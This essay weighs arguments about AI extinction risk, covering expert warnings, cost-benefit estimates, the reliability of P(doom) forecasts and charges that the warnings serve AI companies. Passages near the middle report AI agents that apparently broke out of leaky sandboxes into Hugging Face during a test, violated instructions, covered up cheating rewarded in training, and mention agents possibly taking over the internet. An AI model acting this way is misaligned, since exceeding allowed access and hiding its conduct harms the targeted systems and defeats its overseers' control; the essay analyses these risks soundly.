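In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price offers rules of thumb for risks so new that nobody has learned by trial and error how to handle them. One is to listen to the experts, as far as you can tell who they are. Another is to expect them to say things you don't want to hear, since doing so is part of their job and isn't a reason to doubt them.

Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers at Thiokol, a NASA supplier, who had worked on the O-rings, elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Their managers agreed at first, but then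 a NASA official told them he was "appalled", and they overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded the next day, 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The experts warning about AI are among the most eminent in the field. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, notes that the three most cited AI researchers are all worried. This conclusion is also unwelcome to them, because it means their life's work may have been a terrible mistake.

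Other eminent experts disagree. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. But an outsider who can't tell which camp is wrong has no grounds for picking the more comfortable one. Suppose either Hinton is right and the risk is 10 percent, or LeCun is right and it is practically zero. To put the risk below 1 percent, the outsider would have to be more than 90 percent sure that LeCun is right.

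A common objection is that skill in building AI is not skill in forecasting what it will do to the world. Boisjoly's team had designed the very thing whose failure they predicted. Bengio and Hinton are predicting how systems that nobody has built yet will affect armies, markets and governments. Bengio concedes a good deal of this. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that judging the probabilities takes a background in several fields, "not just in AI". He also admits that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including him, thought abilities like that were decades away. (People who forecast for a hobby or a living haven't done brilliantly either. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention four AI benchmarks for which forecasters made predictions in August 2021. By the following June, the results on two of them lay outside the range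 that the forecasters had been 90 percent sure of.)

I think the objection undermines the percentages but not the warning itself. Bengio's central claim is that nobody currently knows how to make an AI smarter than people behave as its developers intend. That is a claim about the state of his own field rather than a forecast, and he is as well placed to make it as Boisjoly was to say that the seals might fail in the cold. Hubinger said much the same about Anthropic in September 2026. Bengio's Turing Award gives him little authority on how soon such an AI will arrive or whether governments will act in time.

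Another objection is that people who are already worried about AI are more likely to go into AI safety research, so their agreement counts for less. This could also explain Field's finding that the experts who know least about AI safety are the least concerned. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers start out worried, and that half of them go into safety research, along with 2 percent of the other 900. Then 50 of the 68 safety researchers, or 74 percent, would be worried, even though none of them had learned anything that would justify the worry.

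Self-selection is a good reason to discount a consensus among safety researchers. It matters less for Hinton and Bengio, who became known for making AI more capable and joined the public campaign late in their careers. It also doesn't explain the concern that AI Impacts found, because its surveys went to conference authors regardless of what they worked on. Self-selection can work in the other direction too. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, as Coxon concluded, so the people who still build it may be unusually unconcerned about the danger.

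### The cost of being wrong

Price's title is a slogan for the risk management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals and criminal courts already decide who has to prove what by asking which mistake would do more harm. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because sending one real patient home is so much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

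NASA's managers told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a technology that might kill everyone should meet a much higher standard than either, and suggests using that of commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He regards this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. By that standard, a 1 percent risk of extinction is 100,000 times too high.

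Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set the warnings aside. In his view, sceptics have to show that extinction is extraordinarily unlikely, not just unlikely, and allow for the chance that they are mistaken. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing the warnings in a 2023 editorial, since its editors couldn't have had the expertise to be that certain. Bengio applies the same standard to what he calls "no worry" arguments, and finds that they usually fall far short of it.

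This seems right as an argument for paying attention, which takes little effort. It is less obviously an argument for measures that require large sacrifices. Boisjoly's team had a remedy that would have required a short delay and removed nearly all of the danger from cold seals. NASA's reluctance would have been easier to understand if the remedy had been to end space travel.

### What a measure has to achieve

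Whether a particular measure is worth taking depends on four quantities. It is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where

- *p* is the probability of the disaster if nobody takes the measure
- *r* is the share of that probability which the measure removes
- *L* is the loss if the disaster happens
- *C* is the cost of the measure, including any benefits people give up.

If *p* is 1 percent and *L* is 8 billion lives, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. A $100 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. US government agencies routinely spend up to about $10 million to save a life, so this measure would be well worth its cost. If another $100 billion measure removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it would save 800 lives in expectation, at $125 million each, and the money would do much more good elsewhere.

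The joint statements address how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, but not how much a given policy would reduce the risk. The May 2023 statement commits its signers to a nonzero risk of human extinction. The pause letter and the proposed prohibition each name a measure, but neither contains an estimate of how much risk it would remove or what people would lose by it. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still want opposite policies. One may think that researchers would use a six-month pause to halve the risk, while the other thinks they would learn almost nothing in that time.

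In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per head. Jones then supposes that spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its GDP on reducing the risk every year for a decade. For comparison, he estimates that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

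The result depends heavily on how much of the risk spending can eliminate. In Jones's main case, it can eliminate half, and the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If it could eliminate only a tenth, the first dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and the best amount to spend would be nothing. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is probably true, but the 8.1 percent and the one third reflect the ranges he chose for his assumptions. He let the share of the risk that spending can eliminate vary from none to all.

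Shulman and Thornley compare the costs and benefits of a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth at least $646 billion on cautious assumptions, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. However, the 0.1 points combine the probability of a catastrophe with the share of that risk the package would remove, and the main defence of the figure is that a reduction this small should be easy to achieve.

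Most of the money in the package would go on pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, which on the same assumptions would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe. It's easy to believe that $10 billion of research and oversight could do that. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, so it would have to achieve far more to pay for itself.

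How much caution is justified depends on what people would give up by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry about extinction, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Unlike Price's airline passengers, who could have stayed safely at home, Bostrom's patient will die without the operation, just as everyone alive today will eventually die without some drastic advance in medicine. Bostrom finds that under these conditions even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

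If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, delaying it by a year would mean almost 60 million more deaths. A delay that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would save an expected 8 million lives if the risk were 1 percent and 80 million if it were 10 percent, so it would be worthwhile only in the second case. This assumes that superintelligence would quickly defeat disease and ageing, and nobody knows whether it would. Bostrom's calculation also counts only people who already exist, and he wrote in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong that this isn't the view he would endorse all things considered.

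### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd conclusions. In a story that Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises the mathematician Blaise Pascal an enormous reward later if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal assigns to the promise, the mugger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Critics suspect that extinction warnings work the same way, since a large enough loss would seem to justify any precaution, however expensive.

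Price and Bengio both reply that the probabilities in question aren't tiny, and Bengio cites the 5 percent median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows with another story why this reply is insufficient. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The probability of hell is 50 percent, but you would still be a fool to pay, because the decision depends on the probability that paying makes the difference, *p* × *r*.

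A plausible government measure's chance of preventing the disaster is still not very small. A measure that removes a tenth of a 1 percent risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it. People act on much longer odds. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* points out that we routinely guard or insure against risks of one in a million. A commenter on the post adds that almost any sensible precaution looks pointless if you consider small enough instances of it. Looking both ways before you cross the road is a good habit, even though doing it today will almost certainly not save your life.

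The mugger's trick also works only if the reward can grow without limit. *L* becomes astronomically large if it includes everybody who might ever be born, but Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to rely on that argument, because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. Their own calculation, like Jones's main one, gives no weight to future generations.

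The objection has more force against measures that have only a tiny chance of helping and might do harm instead. Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if there are many other equally far-fetched possibilities to weigh against it, such as meeting a second stranger who rewards people for keeping their wallets. The possible benefits and harms of an AI safety measure can offset each other in a similar way. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* observes that most people in AI safety think some respected measures make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. If a measure is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, *r* is zero on average, and multiplying it by 8 billion lives still gives zero. For example, anyone who proposes that a careful company should stop has to explain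 why stopping would reduce the risk more than letting a careless company overtake it would increase the risk.

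## The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Multiplying lives by a probability is only useful if the probability is reliable. In Borel and Rothschild's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, was asked about AI killing everyone and said he would "probably put, like, I don't know, 20 percent chance of that".

The programme's other guest was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks governments should not base policy on such numbers. He and Sayash Kapoor had explained why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for AI as Normal Technology. They reissued it in autumn 2026, when P(doom) was getting more attention than ever from the public and policymakers.

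In a new preface published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They approve of numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They object that policymakers who hear "10 percent" assume a tested method produced the figure, because that is true of most percentages they come across, but no such method exists for extinction by AI.

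### Three ways to back up a probability

If someone told you there was an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask how they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can answer only by counting similar events, calculating from a theory, or asking to be trusted.

To estimate a driver's risk, a car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock notes that Greece's possible exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone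 is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can calculate some risks, such as the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because there are no equations for what AI companies and governments will do.

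Some people have built models to estimate the risk anyway. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent, but warned that a single average is misleading when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's estimate, which is based on six premises, has the same weakness.

The only basis left for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. The reasons the participants gave were mostly speculation. For example, an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe us out.

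*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Their estimates may reflect a gloomier temperament, although they could also reflect a reasonable belief that governments handle every kind of danger badly.

### What a forecaster's record can show

A forecaster who can't explain a probability can still point to a good record on other questions. Superforecasters earned their reputation through such records, but these are very weak evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

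The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Ana and Ben give identical answers to 200 questions about elections, prices and wars, but Ana puts the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030 at 0.1 percent and Ben puts it at 5 percent. If that doesn't happen, Ana's penalty on the question is 0.001², or 0.000001, and Ben's is 0.05², or 0.0025. Over all 201 questions, their average penalties differ by about 0.00001.

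If Ben had given the winner of one election a 71 percent chance instead of 70, his penalty on that question would have fallen from 0.09 to 0.0841. That decrease is more than twice what he lost on the extinction question, so one percentage point on one election affects the scores more than a fifty-fold disagreement about extinction. Humanity's survival would not show that Ben was wrong, because he thought it 95 percent likely, and if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to calculate the scores.

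Narayanan and Kapoor think that asking more questions would hardly help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

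This seems too pessimistic. The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, about 1,000 of those questions would be about events with a chance below 1 percent. Around five of these events would happen, while the forecaster who never goes below 1 percent would have expected ten.

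A computer could answer 100,000 questions, which no person will do. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Researchers may therefore be able to find out which forecasters generally overestimate the probability of rare events. But they still couldn't tell whether a forecaster who is good at predicting rare storms and bankruptcies is also good at predicting an event that has never happened.

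There is some reason to doubt it, because good forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress, as Todd's comparison showed. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' famously hard Millennium Problems that year. But some of the experts he consulted see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. AI abilities tend to rise together, so a series of bad forecasts may be one mistake counted many times.

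Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because they infinitely penalize a forecast of 0 percent for something that then happens, but barely penalize a forecast of 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to trust anyone's estimates, they would choose the superforecasters', which are lower than the AI experts'. The superforecasters' record on AI progress makes that choice somewhat harder to defend.

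### What a government owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit anyone's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object when a company or a private person relies on a guess. A tip for the Kentucky Derby, for example, needs no explanation because people are free to ignore it, whereas governments force people to obey.

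Their example is a restriction on open models, meaning AI models that anyone can download and adapt. Such a rule would hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models, and they deserve a reason they can examine. A forecast of a 5 percent risk doesn't give them one, because the forecasters can't say where the 5 percent came from.

The numbers can also mislead officials. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

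Critics who call the probabilities guesses are right that a bare number is a poor justification for a law. But a government can often justify a law without one. For example, it can cite the attack on Hugging Face to justify requiring companies to keep hacking agents off the internet. The critics' argument also applies to the companies, because a reasonable person can reject the claim that the risk is negligible as well as the claim that it is 10 percent, and the companies built their systems without asking that person. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the forecasts show how clueless everyone is. She also says that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, as was the case with bankers before the financial crisis of 2008.

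Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to adopt policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. He thought governments should also check that their policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high. That test is much harder to pass, because a policy such as better hospital security, for instance, would be worth having in any case but would do little against an AI system that nobody could stop.

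### Reasons to think the danger is small

Someone could agree that all the numbers are guesses and still be terrified, since a risk that nobody can measure might be large. Narayanan and Kapoor are calmer because of a separate argument, made in a long paper in their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, and as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies.

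The paper separates inventing new AI methods from developing products and from adopting them. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, especially where mistakes can kill people. The company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Even outside such areas, people who adopt AI may use it little. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

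In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan used programmers as his main evidence. He said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander agrees that adoption is hard but expects it to go faster. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs where they were invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. He gives even odds that, less than ten years after AI can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs, it will be doing half of that work.

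A bigger problem is that an AI system can be dangerous before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company can automate its own research without waiting for customers. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will abolish most jobs by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of it. The paper's claim about control needs other support, which Narayanan and Kapoor provide partly by arguing that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent.

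"AI as Normal Technology" gives no probabilities, but it makes predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. One is that adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. If hospitals, courts and power companies handed important decisions to AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against the paper's view.

Yann LeCun told Forlini that 2026 incidents like the Hugging Face attack were "totally preventable" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In his view, the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, and the fault lay with their "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them.

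At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun dismissed AI takeover as science fiction, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun argued that outside mathematics and programming, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He also argued that progress comes gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over us. He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

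LeCun seems to be right about the sandboxes, but it is less clear that the agents did as they were told. Other sceptics, writing in Breakthrough Journal, say the agents violated instructions and covered up their cheating. A preventable failure is also only reassuring if people go on to prevent it, which they did not do with the engineering failure of the *Challenger*'s seals.

The comparison with jets holds only if AI improves gradually. Engineers made flying safe by learning from crashes, which works as long as people are still around to learn from them. If AI improves slowly, small accidents should come first and people can correct the faults. If automated research produced a huge jump in a few months, they might not get the chance. Such a jump would be strong evidence against LeCun's position, as would an escape from a sandbox that independent experts had judged secure. If much more capable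 agents stayed inside good sandboxes for several years, his diagnosis would look correct.

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who admit that they have no expertise in AI, compare warnings about it with environmental warnings. They have spent much of their careers separating real environmental problems from predictions that technology would bring disaster. That work taught them to examine exactly how a catastrophe would happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking figures. They say that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and to need less sweeping remedies.

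They read the Hugging Face attack in this light. Training had rewarded cheating whenever nobody noticed it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, and deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. They compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype until something breaks. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in AI models released with reasonable safeguards. Such evidence would remove one of their main reasons for calm.

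They also found a weak point in the RAND team's study of extinction. If an AI could secretly take over enough industry to make deadly quantities of greenhouse gas, it could presumably make more nuclear warheads too. This is a good objection, though it may mean that RAND was too quick to rule out nuclear war. The writers themselves conclude that people should worry about AI catastrophes that fall short of extinction, which are more plausible and bad enough to warrant concern.

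A history of false alarms is a reason to be suspicious of confident predictions of doom, but it is an unusual reference class. Every past prediction of human extinction must have been wrong, or nobody would be here to count them, even if some of the dangers had been severe. People also averted some environmental disasters by heeding warnings, as when governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

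### Deciding without good numbers

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can estimate the risk well. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that people in policy debates already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but don't say how big they think the risks are. He would rather they gave a figure, so that others can see where they disagree.

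Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She worked for Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. She writes that words like "negligible" also express a probability, but that every listener interprets them differently. She thinks rough estimates are useful even when there is very little history to go on. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still have to judge whether a particular move in Ukraine would make another such war more likely.

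Her best example contains a mistake that helps her case. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the first figure to one in a thousand. But a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Nobody could have spotted the contradiction if the sceptic had used only words such as "negligible" and "more worried" instead of numbers.

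Critics of the probabilities find it hard to avoid using them. Véliz says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor call Khan's 15 percent a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that an optimist's figure would be around 0.015 percent.

Decisions also imply probabilities. The measure from the previous section costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. At $10 million per life, it is worth buying if it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which it does if the risk is above one in 80,000. A government that refuses to pay must think that the risk is smaller than this, or that the measure wouldn't work or has other costs.

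Narayanan and Kapoor's central point still holds. Nobody can show that 5 percent is a better estimate than 0.1 percent, so a policy that makes sense only at the higher figure needs some other justification. The $100 billion measure makes sense at either figure, because even at 0.1 percent it would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $125,000 each. A long halt to AI development might well make sense only at 5 percent.

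The objection applies equally to estimates of how much a measure would reduce the risk. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that even the baseline, the risk if nobody tries to prevent the disaster, is unclear. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable so that they can sell them. A P(doom) estimate therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster.

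Even an accurate probability might not help much. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They never asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast could have left the company making the wrong machines. Harford wonders whether swapping P(doom) figures helps people start serious conversations about regulating AI or avoid them.

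### Smaller disasters as early tests

Tetlock usually deals with vague predictions by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happens. As Harford says, this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. That is why his Automatic AI Risks Outlook also covers smaller losses.

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its expert panel about events of this kind. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15 percent by 2031, so five years without such an event would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Cybercrime losses can be checked every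 year. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, and the experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses fast.

Good forecasts of small disasters would make a forecaster more credible, but they may not reveal much about the risk of extinction. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because both obey the same physics, but titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones. Some forecasts of smaller AI disasters are also poor. A LessWrong post, *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, found a prediction market giving AI a 56 percent chance of killing at least 10,000 people but only a 55 percent chance of killing at least 1,000, which is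 impossible. Fewer than 15 people had traded on each question.

Researchers have also looked for events short of deaths that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions about such events. Some of the 2026 warnings can themselves be checked quickly. Amodei worried in September that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If agents became much more capable in that time and nothing like this happened, that would count somewhat against him, but it is hard to say how much because he said only "might" and gave no probability.

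A small disaster could also change the risk it was supposed to indicate. Some of the institute's experts expected a deadly accident to push governments to protect people before anything worse happened. So after an AI accident that killed 50 people, a forecaster might reasonably conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought and still lower their estimate of the chance that it will kill everyone.

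## The charge that the warnings serve the companies

People who can't check a forecast often ask what the forecaster stands to gain from it. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its seven founders together held shares worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). One founder, Dario Amodei, has given some of the best-known warnings about AI, so it is natural to wonder whether such warnings contributed to the founders' wealth.

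Critics make three separate charges. The first is that a warning advertises the product, since anything that could kill everyone must be very powerful. The second is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to their own advantage, here by frightening governments into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The third is that talk of dangerous machines shifts blame from the people who build them to the technology. People often conflate these charges, but they predict different behaviour. A company seeking regulatory capture should be asking for new laws, which are of no use to one that only wants publicity.

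### Fear as advertising

In March 2023 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a column by Brian Merchant headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". OpenAI's earlier handling of its text generator GPT-2 helps to explain this suspicion. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might misuse it. The decision brought OpenAI a lot of press. Nine months later it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

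Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, doubted the warnings for a related reason. She told the *Observer* in June 2023 that the company leaders giving them "could actually pause AI if they wanted to". She thought they were being disingenuous because they had kept building it.

Jacob Coxon wrote when he left Anthropic that executives tone down their fears for the press. If the warnings were advertising, company staff would have no reason to hide their worst fears and should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon's former colleague Samuel Marks reported that more senior staff are generally more worried. His remark proves little alone, because senior staff also tend to own more shares, but it carries more weight alongside Coxon's. Both men, however, were describing private conversations that outsiders can't check.

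Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Constantin reports that Coxon told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from pushing up the company's valuation. He may have gained other things, such as fame, but he could hardly have known how far his post would spread. His case shows that someone can still believe the warnings after giving up shares, but not that the executives who kept theirs are equally sincere.

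Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving, and that the warnings were not "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would give up their equity once the share sale brought in billions. A better test is whether the company accepts policies that would lower the value of everyone's shares, because one employee giving up his own would not make anyone safer.

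The advertising charge also does not easily explain why people outside AI companies share the view. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, before any AI company existed, that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio made their careers in universities. The AI Impacts surveys, which went to published researchers regardless of employer, also found widespread concern. Some academics have industry money or hope to get it, but that is unlikely to explain the opinions of several hundred people.

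A milder version of the charge, which is easier to defend, is that a company's leaders can be honestly afraid of AI and then discover that their fear is good for business. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, and it said in its share prospectus that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. On this account, Anthropic advertises its caution, and the danger of AI gives customers a reason to pay for it.

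### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, includes a prospectus for investors. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

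Wang and Soni (2026), who had read a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing a month earlier, wrote in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Risk factors take up 93 of the published filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, devoted about 38 of its filing's 277 pages to them.

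The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing are not good evidence of sincerity. US law requires a company to disclose risks to investors before it sells them shares, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. Disclosure also protects the company, since shareholders who lose money can't easily claim that nobody told them. Long lists of risks are common for the same reason, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings and spoke to CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's staff had already talked about extinction in front of tens of millions of people, so its lawyers could hardly have left the subject out.

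The wording is more informative than the fact that a warning appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger behind thezvi, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. He thinks it played down the danger quite a lot. That is awkward for the advertising charge. Investors are the people most likely to pay for terrifying power, and Anthropic made less of the terror in front of them than its own employees had on social media. (The founders' letter to shareholders does hint at the sales pitch, with its remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".)

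Anthropic's prospectus supports a different complaint, that the company doesn't act on its fears. Mowshowitz understood Anthropic to be telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, the development that frightened Coxon most. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access whether or not other companies did, but would accept the rest of Amodei's plan for a slower pace only if the whole industry did. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic called a steady stream of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and that it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while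 admitting that safety might not keep up.

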